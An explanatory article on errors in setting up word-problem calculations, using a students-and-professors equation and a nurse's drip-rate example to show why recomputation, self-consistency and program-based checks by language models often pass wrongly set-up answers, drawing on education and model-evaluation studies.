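# Errors that survive recomputation: when a check repeats a wrongly set-up calculation

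## Setting up a calculation and working it out

A word problem describes a situation in ordinary language, from which the solver has to find a number. Students solve word problems in school, and a nurse solves one when turning a prescription into a drip rate. The solver first turns the text into mathematics by choosing the equations or formula, the quantities that go into them and the units. These choices are the set-up. The solver then uses algebra and arithmetic to get from the set-up to the answer, which someone who had never read the problem could also do.

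Mistakes can occur at either stage. A wrong product or a lost minus sign is a calculation error. A set-up error is a mistake in the equations, quantities, units or formula, so correct arithmetic still gives a wrong answer.

The sentence "There are six times as many students as professors at this university" translates to S = 6P, where S is the number of students and P is the number of professors, because the smaller number must be multiplied by six to equal the larger. Many people write 6S = P instead. If the university has 300 professors, they divide 300 by six and get 50 students. The division is correct, and a calculator gives the same result. Schools teach pupils to check their work by putting the answer back into the equation, and this check also succeeds, since 6 × 50 = 300. Recomputation means working out the same set-up again, whether by hand, by a model or by a program. Here it agrees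 with the wrong answer because it starts from the wrong equation. The error can be found only by going back to the original sentence, which implies 1,800 students.

The same thing happens in longer solutions, where it is harder to spot. Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025), in *MathEDU*, collected 4,048 solutions that six university students wrote to word problems, and asked three experts in mathematics education to mark them. In one problem, two trains of equal length run in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h, and the faster passes the slower in 144 seconds. The task is to find the length of each train. The student subtracted the speeds to get 10 km/h, converted this to 100/36 metres per second, multiplied by 144 and answered 400 metres. The arithmetic is correct, but the student mistook the combined length of the trains for the length of one. The faster train must gain both lengths to pass the slower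 one completely, so each train is 200 metres long. The experts marked the last line, 100/36 × 144 = 400, as the error, although the equation is true.

### The students-and-professors problem

The university example comes from research on how people learn algebra. James Kaput and John Clement described it in a 1979 letter to a journal, according to Kim, Phang and colleagues in *POETIC*, a study of a teaching tool. The best-known experiment followed in 1981, when Clement, Jack Lochhead and George Monk gave the problem to 150 calculus-level students (Thomas, 1994). The students only had to write an equation using S and P, so the task tested the first stage by itself.

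Of these engineering students, 37% got it wrong, and *Modeling Abstract Numeric Relations Using Concrete Notations* (Landy, Brookes and Smout, 2011) notes that the great majority of the errors were reversals such as 6S = P. In a second group of 47 students taking algebra outside the sciences, 57% got it wrong. Errors were much more common with a slightly harder ratio. *Styles Of Thinking* (Ehrlich, Soloway and Abbott, 1982) reports a version in which, for every four people who order cheesecake at a restaurant, five order strudel. Only 27% of the class wrote a correct equation, such as 5C = 4S. The typical wrong answer was 4C = 5S.

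In videotaped interviews, Clement and his co-workers found two habits that led students to this mistake. Some students copied the order of the words into the order of the symbols: six, students, professors. Others used the letters as labels, so that 6S meant "six students" and P meant "one professor", and used the equals sign only to place the two side by side. Copying the word order cannot be the whole explanation. Landy and colleagues cite an analysis by Jose Mestre and Lochhead of college students in Israel, the United States and Japan, in which reversals were at least as common when an aerial photograph of five cows and a pig replaced the sentence.

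Landy and colleagues blame a clash between English and algebraic notation. English puts "six" next to "students", while the correct equation puts the 6 next to P. In a small experiment with 16 undergraduates, they varied the wording and the form of the equation so that the two layouts matched in some items and clashed in others. Reversals averaged 76% where they clashed and 13% where they matched. The items were difficult and came one after another, which probably raised the first figure. Even so, carelessness is a poor explanation for such a large gap. The wording and the notation together led people towards one particular wrong equation, and they would lead a second reader of the same sentence towards it too.

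Skill at working out a calculation seems to offer little protection against setting it up wrongly. Travis (1981), in *Error Analysis in Solving Algebra Word Problems*, observed first-year university students and started from the view that people who solve equations successfully often have just as much trouble with word problems. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, found that beginning algebra students did better on simple story problems than on the equivalent equations, so words alone are not the obstacle. Students can often reason out a small story without writing any algebra, but they have trouble when they must turn the story into an equation.

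Substituting numbers can expose the error in 6S = P. If there are six students there is one professor, and putting those values into the equation gives 36 = 1, which is false. In interviews with ten engineering students, Kim and colleagues suggested writing down pairs of numbers that fitted the story before writing the equation. Every student produced correct pairs, but most still wrote a wrong equation. The pairs did help six students notice that something was wrong and eventually correct it. One student, on seeing that his numbers didn't match his equation, first changed the numbers.

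### Language models and the checks on their work

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Current models solve word problems by writing out a solution. In chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate steps before the answer, so most of the set-up is visible, usually in the opening lines. Process-level checking judges each step, while older methods judged only the final answer.

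Models make both kinds of error. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,000 answers that three language models gave to sound mathematical questions, and trained annotators found 610 of them wrong. The annotators labelled each wrong answer by its earliest fatal mistake. They called it a logic error if the first equation was wrong, and a computing error if the equation was right but the working was wrong. An answer that begins with a wrong equation and later evaluates 5 + 5 + 2 as 10 therefore counts as a logic error. Of the wrong answers, 317 (52%) had logic errors, 232 (38%) had computing errors, and 61 were incomplete or badly expressed.

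These classes do not exactly match set-up errors and calculation errors. The logic class also includes solutions that omit a case, and the computing class includes wrong numbers put into a right equation, which are set-up errors. The three models also date from 2024, and today's are far stronger. The 52% is therefore a rough guide at best, but it suggests that set-up errors are not rare compared with arithmetic slips. When Liang and colleagues asked two stronger models to correct the wrong answers, GPT-4o fixed 82% of the logic errors and 66% of the computing errors, and DeepSeek-R1 also fixed a larger share of the logic errors. Neither model had to determine first whether an answer was wrong.

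Finding out that something needs fixing is the job of a check, and three are in common use.

A critic is a language model that reads a solution and judges whether, and where, it is wrong. A step-level critic judges each step in turn. In the solution that ends in 50 students, the line 300 ÷ 6 = 50 follows from the line before it, and confirming this repeats the second stage. The line 6S = P comes first, so to judge it the critic has to go back to the sentence about the university and work out its own equation, which repeats the first stage. A critic may do both, but a verdict of "correct" with no explanation doesn't show whether it did.

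Early results show that a model can score well at judging whether answers are right and still be poor at detecting or locating errors. In repeated runs, Liang and colleagues' models told right answers from wrong ones with an average accuracy of 78%. About 70% of the answers were right, so a critic that approved everything would have scored nearly as well. The models' F1 score for detecting wrong answers, which falls when a critic misses errors or raises false alarms, was 43%. Hsu and colleagues tested o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, on their student solutions. It scored about 95% on a measure similar to F1 when it only had to judge whether a solution was right, but the equations it picked out as wrong exactly matched those the experts had marked in only 42% of cases.

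In a program check, a model writes code for the problem or the solution, and an interpreter (the software that executes code) runs it. This almost eliminates arithmetic slips, so few checks repeat the second stage more reliably. But the interpreter receives only the code. If the model copies 6S = P from the solution, the program prints 50. If the model writes new code from the problem text, it repeats the first stage, and the check is as reliable as that new reading.

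There is some evidence that the change of form helps people. Ehrlich and colleagues gave the cheesecake problem to students who had taken at least one programming course. Of those asked to write an equation, 43% got it right, compared with 78% of those asked to write a program that would calculate the number of cheesecakes from the number of strudels. A third group, asked for a mathematical function that did the same, reached 69%, so much of the gain may have come from having to treat one number as the input and the other as the output. Asking for a function made no reliable difference for students who had never programmed. All of these students started from the text, whereas a model writing code to check a solution has somebody else's finished equation to copy.

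Self-consistency means sampling several solutions from one model and taking the most common answer. Each sample begins with the problem text, so the method repeats both the setup and the working out. It works well against mistakes that vary between samples, since a lost sign in one solution is unlikely to appear in most of the others. It works less well against mistakes that the wording invites, because many samples can share them. Of the engineering students, 63% were right, so a vote among them would have chosen the correct equation, S = 6P. On the cheesecake problem, only 27% were right and one wrong answer, 4C = 5S, was especially common. A vote could easily have chosen it, and adding more voters would only have made it look more reliable.

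This matters more now that people no longer read every solution themselves. Developers train models on large collections of machine-written problems and answers that may contain errors, and Liang and colleagues built their test partly to see whether models can clean such collections. Students also learn from model-written explanations. Hsu and colleagues point to earlier work in which fluent but misleading output often persuaded users and models sometimes endorsed a student's faulty reasoning. In such settings, the reader usually gets an answer and a report that it passed a check.

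"The numbers check out" is accurate as a statement about the arithmetic, 6 × 50 = 300, but most readers will take it as a statement about the university. They cannot tell which one was checked unless they know whether the checker started from the sentence or from the equation.

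## Four kinds of set-up error

The four kinds of set-up error are a wrong equation, a misread quantity, a wrong unit and a misapplied formula. Telling them apart is useful because a check that catches a wrong unit may miss a misread number. A calculation nurses do for patients on a drip can illustrate all four.

A doctor orders a drug at 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The patient weighs 154 lb, or 69.9 kg, and the bag holds 400 mg of the drug in 250 mL of fluid. The nurse has to calculate the pump rate in millilitres per hour.

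The patient weighs 69.853 kg and needs 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is 20,956 micrograms, or 20.956 mg, an hour. Each millilitre of fluid contains 400 ÷ 250 = 1.6 mg, so the pump must deliver 20.956 ÷ 1.6 = 13.1 mL an hour.

### One pump, four wrong rates

A wrong equation connects the quantities in a way that doesn't fit the situation. If the nurse multiplies the hourly dose by the concentration instead of dividing, the pump runs at 20.956 × 1.6 = 33.5 mL an hour, and the patient gets more than two and a half times the intended dose. The input numbers and units are all correct. Students who wrote 6S = P for the university made the same kind of mistake.

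Misreading a quantity puts a wrong number into a correct equation. If the nurse reads 800 mg on the bag instead of 400 mg, the concentration comes out as 3.2 mg per millilitre and the rate as 6.5 mL an hour, half of what the patient needs.

In a wrong-unit error, a correct number has the wrong unit attached, or a conversion uses the wrong factor. Taking 154 lb as 154 kg gives 28.9 mL an hour, more than twice the right rate. A checker can tell this from a misread quantity by going back to the order and the bag, where the number 154 appears but the misread 800 does not.

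A misapplied formula is one that is correct for a different kind of problem. Doctors order some drugs by the minute without regard to weight, and for those the hourly dose is the ordered dose times 60. Here that formula gives 300 micrograms (0.3 mg) an hour and a pump rate of 0.19 mL an hour, a seventieth of the right one. Multiplying by the concentration, by contrast, is the wrong way to find a pump rate for any drug. But a nurse who knew the right formula and forgot the weight would also multiply the ordered dose only by 60, so calling this error a misapplied formula involves some guesswork about how it arose.

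| Error | What the nurse does | Calculation | Rate (mL/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 × 69.853 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Wrong equation | Multiplies by the concentration | 5 × 69.853 × 60 ÷ 1,000 × 1.6 | 33.5 |
| Misread quantity | Reads 800 mg for 400 mg | 5 × 69.853 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Wrong unit | Takes 154 lb as 154 kg | 5 × 154 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 1.6 | 28.9 |
| Misapplied formula | Leaves out the weight | 5 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 1.6 | 0.19 |

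Each calculation in the table gives the rate beside it, so redoing the arithmetic confirms all four wrong rates, just as it confirms 13.1. Using a different person or machine doesn't change the result. Redoing the arithmetic can expose a calculation error, though. A nurse who correctly sets up 20.956 ÷ 1.6 but writes 11.3 will probably get 13.1 on a second attempt, and the disagreement shows that something is wrong.

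A solution can contain both a set-up error and an arithmetic error, and recomputation may find only one of them. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on examination-style engineering problems, using programs that generate each problem together with the intermediate values of a correct solution. One problem asked for the viscosity of a gas, sulphur hexafluoride, and supplied the formula. The constant in that formula works only if the molar mass is in grams and the diameter of the molecule is in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The model, Qwen3-235B, converted them to kilograms and metres, which would be good practice with most formulas. It then divided 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, when the correct quotient is about 6.763 × 10¹³.

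An automatic arithmetic check redid the division, got about 6.763 × 10¹³ and flagged the line. But correcting the division makes the answer far worse, since the true viscosity is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds. The unit error is in the earlier conversions, so redoing the division cannot correct it.

Gull and colleagues also planted 60 misstated rules in correct solutions without changing any numbers. For example, the hydraulic radius of a channel is its area divided by its wetted perimeter. They swapped the two in the stated formula but left the calculation, 6.48 ÷ 7.5 = 0.864, unchanged. Because the answers were still right, only the wording could reveal the errors. The arithmetic check flagged none of the 60, and the best of four critic models recognised 22 as errors, compared with 52 of 60 one-digit slips.

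### Borderline cases

Liang and colleagues separate logic errors from computing errors by whether the first equation is right. This rule works well for two of the four pump errors. Multiplying by the concentration and leaving out the weight both make the first equation wrong, so both are logic errors.

The other two kinds are harder to classify because the same mistake can be a computing error or a logic error, depending on how the nurse starts. If the nurse starts with the equation in words, "dose times weight times 60, divided by concentration", the equation is right, and putting in the wrong weight of 154 kg afterwards is a computing error. If the nurse starts with numbers and writes 5 × 154 × 60 ÷ 1,600, with the concentration in micrograms per millilitre, the equation is wrong from the beginning and the mistake is a logic error. Misreading 400 mg as 800 mg can also be classified either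 way. For choosing a check, it is more useful to call a mistake a set-up error if a second person who starts from the same equation, numbers and units would get the same wrong answer.

#### A wrong conversion factor

Suppose the nurse believes that a milligram is 100 micrograms, when it is 1,000. The hourly dose becomes 209.56 mg and the rate 131 mL, ten times too high. The equation is right, so under Liang and colleagues' rule this is a computing error. But everyone who uses the factor of 100 will get 131 mL, so it is a set-up error, specifically a wrong unit.

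A nurse who knows the right factor but misplaces the decimal point also gets 131. That is a calculation error, and a second attempt would probably expose it. Because both mistakes give the same answer, only the written working can show which one the nurse made.

People can catch wrong factors if they work from the problem itself. Gull and colleagues planted 20 faults in their own problem templates, including a conversion of kilopascals to pascals by a factor of 100, a flipped sign and a wrong exponent. Three experts in each branch of engineering reviewed the templates without knowing which were faulty. They had to solve an example from each template by hand before seeing its solution, and they rejected every planted fault.

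#### A premature rounding

Rounding the concentration from 1.6 to 2 mg per millilitre gives 10.5 mL an hour, a fifth too low. Liang and colleagues count bad approximations as computing errors, which fits this case well. A checker who starts from 400 mg and 250 mL and keeps the decimals will get 13.1, but one who starts from the rounded 2 will get 10.5 again.

The rounding often does no harm. Using 69.9 kg for the patient's weight leaves the right answer at 13.1, although it changes two of the wrong ones, to 33.6 and 6.6. Exam-style problems can be stricter about rounding. Of 126 answers from the five highest-scoring models that Gull and colleagues' check marked wrong, 38 were within 0.2% of the correct value but failed because they didn't have the number of digits the question required.

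#### The right answer to a different question

In one kind of set-up error, the solver correctly calculates a quantity the problem didn't ask for. A nurse who reports "21" has correctly found how many milligrams of the drug the patient needs each hour, but the pump's rate is set in millilitres. The student who gave 400 metres as the length of one train had correctly found the combined length of two. *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems* (Ding, Ma and Yan, 2024) gives an example in which the problem asks how many push-ups and crunches David did, but the solver works out how many Zachary did.

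They call this a comprehension error. Liang and colleagues might treat the nurse's answer as incomplete and put it in their third class, errors of expression. The mistake fits best with the misread quantities, because a solver also has to read correctly which quantity the problem asks for. Repeating the calculation gives 21 again.

### How common each kind is

Published error counts use their own categories, which match these four kinds only roughly. Jason Wei and colleagues included an early breakdown in the 2022 paper that introduced chain of thought. According to *Masked Thought* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Wei's group attributed more than half of the errors to misunderstanding the problem or to incoherent steps.

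Small models showed a similar pattern two years later. Ding and colleagues examined 70 wrong solutions to school problems and found 25 logic errors, 24 comprehension errors, 7 equations that did not match the text and only 14 calculation errors, a fifth of the total. The models were weak even for 2024, and some of the logic errors may have come after a correct set-up.

The largest collection of errors suggests that misunderstanding becomes rarer as models improve. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 15 models attempt each problem in four sets ten times. The problems ranged from elementary to college level, and the models produced 304,865 wrong solutions. GPT-4o compared these with the correct answers and described what had gone wrong, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 39 types.

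Misunderstanding what the problem required made up 12% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors and 5% of the newer o1-mini's. The number of such errors fell by 84%, from 10,907 to 1,699, while errors of all types fell by about 62%. Among Llama 3.1 models, the share fell from 14% for the smallest to 9% for the largest. Other mistakes appeared as the simple ones went away. Failure to examine boundary conditions made up 2% of GPT-4o's errors but none of GPT-3.5-turbo's, perhaps because the weaker model went wrong before it got that far.

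These shares understate set-up errors as a whole, because wrong formulas and overlooked constraints each have their own cluster. Liang and colleagues' figure of 52% for logic errors is broader.

#### Engineering problems

For newer models, the best evidence comes from Gull and colleagues, who collected 137 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b gave to engineering problems. Three experts in the relevant branch of engineering read each answer without knowing which model had written it. They chose from six error categories: hallucination (a value or equation found in no engineering reference), set-up or assumption, formula or principle, unit, sign, and calculation.

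The experts decided that 7 of the 137 answers contained no error. By majority, they found calculation errors in 87 of the other 130 (67%), a wrong formula or principle in 23, a wrong set-up or assumption in 13, a wrong sign in 4 and a hallucination in 3. Formula, set-up and hallucination errors together account for 39 answers (30%). No answer had a majority for a unit error, and the experts identified one in only 1 of the 411 individual readings.

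Calculation errors are now the most common kind, which appears to reverse the older results. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma answered without a separate reasoning phase, in which a model works through a problem before writing its solution. Calculation errors made up 57 of their 77 mistakes (74%), compared with 30 of 53 (57%) for the two models that reasoned first. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose from 85% to 97% and Gemma's from 87% to 94%. The experts did not read the answers these two models gave with reasoning on, but those answers probably contained a smaller share of arithmetic errors.

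Many of the set-up errors came from the weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, which made 18 conceptual errors, 18 calculation errors and all three hallucinations. Supplying the governing equations raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%, partly because it left fewer answers blank, but hardly changed the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini. This suggests that gpt-oss-20b had much more trouble recalling the right formula than the other two did. Offering Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter made little difference to their accuracy, but GPT-5.4 mini used it on only 18% of the problems.

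The near absence of unit errors is harder to interpret. Models may have become good at units, but the test also made such errors unlikely by requiring models to list every known value with its unit before starting. The program that marked the final answers also accepted values that were off by certain unit factors, such as the factor of 1,000 between metres and millimetres, so an answer with a missed conversion could be marked right and never reach the experts. The result therefore provides little evidence about settings such as hospitals, where one calculation can mix pounds, milligrams and micrograms.

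### Why the counts disagree

Researchers divide up the same mistakes in different ways. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, a paper on training models to reason, use eight labels. Three of them come close to the kinds of set-up error described here: modeling error for wrong equations, conceptual error for unsuitable formulas, and prompt misinterpretation for misread questions or quantities. They have no label for units. Gull and colleagues have one for units but none for a number that the solver copied wrongly from the question. The pump errors would probably receive these labels:

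| Pump error | Liang and colleagues | Yari and Koto | Gull and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the concentration | Logic | Modeling | Formula |
| Reading 800 mg for 400 mg | Computing or logic | Prompt misinterpretation | No obvious label |
| Taking 154 lb as 154 kg | Computing or logic | Prompt misinterpretation | Unit |
| Leaving out the weight | Logic | Conceptual or modeling | Formula |
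| Writing 11.3 for 13.1 | Computing | Calculation | Calculation |

Papers can also use similar names for different errors. For Gull and colleagues, a sign error may be a minus sign lost in the algebra, which is a calculation error, or a force pointing the wrong way, which is a wrong equation. Ding and colleagues use both "formula error" and "equation error" for a single class. In their example, two fifths of 200 students are boys, and the solver calculates 200 × (1 − 2/5) = 120 boys. That is the number of girls, so the mistake could just as well be a comprehension error.

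Many wrong solutions contain more than one mistake, and studies differ on which to count. Suppose the nurse miscalculates when converting the weight, getting 68.9 kg, and then wrongly multiplies by the concentration. Liang and colleagues classify a solution by its earliest error, so they would count this as a computing error. The experts in the engineering study checked their categories from most basic to least and chose the first that applied, so they would record a wrong formula. Sun and colleagues would count both. If solutions like this are common, the choice of rule alone could change the totals substantially.

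Even with the same list and rule, people and models don't always choose the same label. Liang and colleagues' annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for computing errors on simple problems and 0.70 on challenging ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Language models did worse. When told that an answer was wrong and asked to pick one of three error types, the best of 14 models was right about 64% of the time, compared with 52% for always answering "logic".

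Sun and colleagues found that broad, fixed categories contributed to unreliable labelling. They had GPT-4o label the same errors ten times using nine predefined types, and ten times using nine types drawn from their clusters. It was right 36% of the time with the predefined types and 83% with the clustered ones. Its consistency rose from 18% to 82%, where 100% means that repeated labels never vary. Claude 3.5 improved by a similar amount. Counts in which a model assigned fixed labels without a human check therefore deserve little trust.

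The mix of errors also depends on how hard the problems are. In the engineering study, calculation errors made up 92% of the errors the experts recorded on easy problems and 60% on advanced ones, while wrong formulas rose from 3% to 29%. An easy problem may only require putting numbers into one familiar formula, which leaves little to get wrong except the arithmetic.

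## Why a recomputation agrees with the wrong answer

A check is useful only if right answers pass it more often than wrong ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of right answers that pass by the share of wrong answers that pass. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass, the ratio is 3, and a pass triples the odds that an answer is right. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves those odds unchanged.

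Recomputation passes an answer if the new result matches the old one. Correct calculation gives only one result for a given set-up, and a solution whose only error is in the set-up already has that result. Recomputation therefore passes it every time, just as it passes a right answer, so the ratio of the two pass rates is 1.

A checker's carelessness doesn't change the ratio. Someone who slips in 2% of calculations will pass 98% of the right answers and 98% of the answers with set-up errors, so the ratio is still 1. The argument depends on the checker accepting the equations, quantities and units as written.

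### A hundred solutions

Suppose a model solves 100 problems. It gets 80 right, makes a calculation error in 5 and a set-up error in 15, so 20% of its answers are wrong. Recomputing all 100 exposes the 5 calculation errors. Of the 95 answers that pass, 15 (15.8%) are wrong. A second recomputation exposes no more errors, however accurate it is.

Right answers outnumber set-up errors by 80 to 15 both before and after the check. Right answers pass 1.33 times as often as wrong answers overall, because 15 of the 20 wrong answers pass, and this small difference comes entirely from the calculation errors. With 15 calculation errors and 5 set-up errors, the same check would leave 5 wrong answers among 85, or 5.9%. Recomputation would therefore have been worthwhile on the engineering problems of Gull and colleagues, where two thirds of the errors were in the calculation, but it catches fewer errors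 as models get better at arithmetic.

Now suppose that the checker rereads each problem and writes its own equations, but makes the same mistake as the solver in 60% of the 15 misread problems. It passes 9 of those wrong answers and catches the other 6, so 9 of the 89 answers that pass are wrong, or 10.1%.

| Check | Answers that pass | Wrong among them | Share wrong | Ratio for set-up errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
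| None | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| Recomputation | 95 | 15 | 15.8% | 1 |
| Fresh reading, 60% of misreadings shared | 89 | 9 | 10.1% | 1.67 |
| Fresh reading, 10% of misreadings shared | 81.5 | 1.5 | 1.8% | 10 |

The figures for a fresh reading slightly overstate its benefit, because they assume the checker never misreads a problem the solver understood. If the checker wrongly rejected 5 of the 80 right answers, the 10.1% would rise to 10.7%.

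### How often two readers share a mistake

The 60% is an illustration. The real figure depends on how often the checker also fails on problems the solver got wrong, and how often their wrong answers then match. For example, a checker that fails on three quarters of the problems the solver misread, and gives the same wrong answer in 80% of those failures, shares 60% of the misreadings. Tieman and Markou (2026) make a similar distinction in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models.

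*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a checker would repeat a smaller share of the solver's errors. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, which is a reason to doubt that better models will check each other better.

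A standard formula connects shared errors to the correlation between two readers. If they err on fractions p₁ and p₂ of problems, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the fraction on which both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the solver and checker each misread 15% of problems. If their misreadings are uncorrelated, both misread 2.25% of problems, which is 15% of the solver's misreadings. For the checker to share 60% of the solver's misreadings, the correlation must be about 0.53. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula for correlation to pairs of open-weight models that judged the same true-or-false claims, and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their written verdicts. With a correlation of 0.25, the checker would share 36% of the solver's misreadings, and 6.3% of the answers that pass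 the check would be wrong.

That would be much better than recomputation. Two readers can also misread a word problem in different ways, so that their answers differ and the check catches the error, whereas two models that misjudge a true-or-false claim always agree. But a misleading sentence affects everyone who reads it, as the students-and-professors problem shows, so the correlation on such problems may be well above 0.25.

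### Programs written from the problem text

A program written to check an answer may repeat the solver's error even if the model that writes it has seen only the problem, because the wording that misled the solver may mislead that model too. A matching answer may therefore not be the independent support it appears to be.

Program-aided solving was first used to avoid arithmetic errors. PAL and Program of Thoughts, two methods from 2023, left the calculation to an interpreter. ProVe, from 2024, uses programs to check solutions. A model translates each written solution into code, and the solution counts only if the code gives the same answer. This is recomputation, because the program follows the solution's own steps. Lu, Geng and Luo describe this earlier work in *ACED* (2026) and test programs written from the problem alone.

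For each problem, a small model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, writes 16 solutions in words. A model 14 times its size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes 16 programs without seeing any of the solutions. The most common written answer stands unless the programs give a strong enough reason to replace it. If w written solutions and p programs give a certain answer, its score is

(w + 1)(p + 1)⁴.

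The answer with the highest score wins, and a tie goes to the written majority. Lu and colleagues chose the fourth power by trying different settings on 500 training problems. That exponent gives the programs far more influence than the written solutions.

In one problem, three people run 52 miles in total. Amber runs 8 miles and Micah runs 3.5 times as far, so the third, Ahito, runs 52 − 8 − 28 = 16 miles. Seven written solutions gave 16 and seven gave 14, and the tie-break settled on 14. All 16 programs printed 16. The right answer scored 8 × 17⁴, or 668,168, while the wrong one scored 8 × 1, or 8.

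#### What the programs fixed

On the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the written majority was right on 419. With the programs, that rose to 1,146, with 733 wrong answers fixed and 6 right ones spoiled. On SVAMP, another collection, accuracy rose from 54% to 91%.

Much of this came from using a stronger model, but reading the problem afresh also seems to have helped. For 390 problems, the majority answer was wrong but the written solutions included the right one. ProVe, using the same two models, recovered a net 235 of these. Programs written from the problem recovered 350, even when the choice was limited to answers the small model had already given.

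The program writer's prompt also mattered. Lu and colleagues told it to look closely at the final question and identify exactly which quantity to find. The programs' majority answer was right on 1,143 problems with this prompt, compared with 1,090 with a simpler prompt that only requested code to solve the problem. The number of right answers spoiled also fell from 21 to 9. The interpreter was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from how the model read and set up the problem.

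Lu and colleagues also replaced the small solver with Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size as the program writer. Its majority answer was right on 1,053 problems. The programs fixed 152 answers and spoiled 36, raising the total to 1,169. They spoiled about one answer for every four they fixed, compared with one for every 122 with the small solver.

Their counts are detailed enough to estimate a likelihood ratio, if an answer "passes" when the rule leaves it in place:

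| Solver | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Ratio | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 413 of 419 (98.6%) | 42 of 900 (4.7%) | 21 | 9.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1,017 of 1,053 (96.6%) | 47 of 266 (17.7%) | 5.5 | 4.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter solver was wrong on 20% of the problems, the same share as in the example of a hundred solutions. After the programs checked its answers, 4.4% of the surviving answers were wrong, compared with 10.1% in that example. The objection is therefore partly right, since a program written from the problem text can be strong evidence. But the ratio fell from 21 to 5.5 when the solver became as capable as the checker, probably because the small solver made many simple mistakes that almost any other reader would avoid, while the larger solver's mistakes were harder to avoid. The ratio for set-up errors alone is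 probably lower than 5.5, because the wrong answers also include arithmetic slips.

#### Six right answers that the programs spoiled

Lu and colleagues examined all six right answers that the programs spoiled for the small solver. In each case, the program did the arithmetic correctly but calculated the wrong thing.

| Problem | Right answer | Programs' answer | Programs for wrong / right answer | Mistake |
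|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on canvas bags | 160 | 288 | 15 / 1 | Takes $4 as the cost of a pack, when it is the cost of a bag |
| Cost of a pair of contact lenses | 2 | 1 | 13 / 0 | Divides by the number of lenses |
| Distance left to drive | 655 | 1,630 | 16 / 0 | Subtracts one day's driving, when the problem needs four |
| Newton's apples | 11 | 10 | 6 / 0 | Leaves out an apple he kept |
| Price of marbles | 92 | 532.47 | 6 / 0 | Compounds a 20% rise, when each rise is on the original price |
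| Trip with a return from halfway | 2 | 1 | 16 / 0 | Leaves out the detour |

In the contact-lens problem, Pete buys two boxes of single-use lenses. Each box holds 90 lenses, lasts him 45 days and costs $100 before a 10% discount. The task is to find the cost of each pair. Two boxes cost $180 and hold 180 lenses, or 90 pairs, so a pair costs $180 ÷ 90 = $2. Thirteen programs gave $1, the cost of a single lens ($180 ÷ 180), and none gave $2.

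Running those thirteen programs again would produce $1 every time. The discount and the division are calculated correctly, and the answer is in dollars, as it should be. The mistake shows only when someone compares the division with the word "pair" in the question. The 45 days are another clue, since 90 lenses last that long if Pete uses two a day.

All 16 programs agreed on the wrong answer in two of the problems. In the driving problem, the two answers imply a journey of 1,955 with 325 covered each day. Subtracting four days of driving leaves 655, the correct answer, but the programs subtracted only one day and got 1,630. The score that Lu and colleagues report implies that 11 of the 16 written solutions gave 655 and none gave 1,630. The small model's majority answer was therefore correct, but the wrong answer from the larger model's programs replaced it.

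Using more programs did not solve the problem. With 8 programs per question, the rule changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, and with 16 or 32 it changed 6.

These six cases were found because the programs and the written solutions disagreed. If both misread a problem in the same way, the wrong answer stays in place. Any such shared misreadings are among the wrong answers that survived, 42 with the small solver and 47 with the larger one. Lu and colleagues did not examine those, or the 36 right answers that became wrong with the larger solver, so it is unknown how many were set-up errors.

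### Errors that repeat in every sample

The 16 matching programs are an example of a wider pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model makes it every time. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original, and as inconsistent otherwise.

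An agreement check cannot catch a self-consistent error. If an answer passes only when all 15 samples match it, every self-consistent error passes by definition, while a few right answers fail because one sample differs. The likelihood ratio of a pass (right answers to self-consistent errors) is therefore at most 1 and usually slightly below it. Agreement still gives some information about errors in general, though *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found it a weak guide on hard science and mathematics questions.

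Tan and colleagues tested several ways of detecting errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges below cover the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
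|---|---|---|
| How much the meaning varies between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| How probable the model found its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
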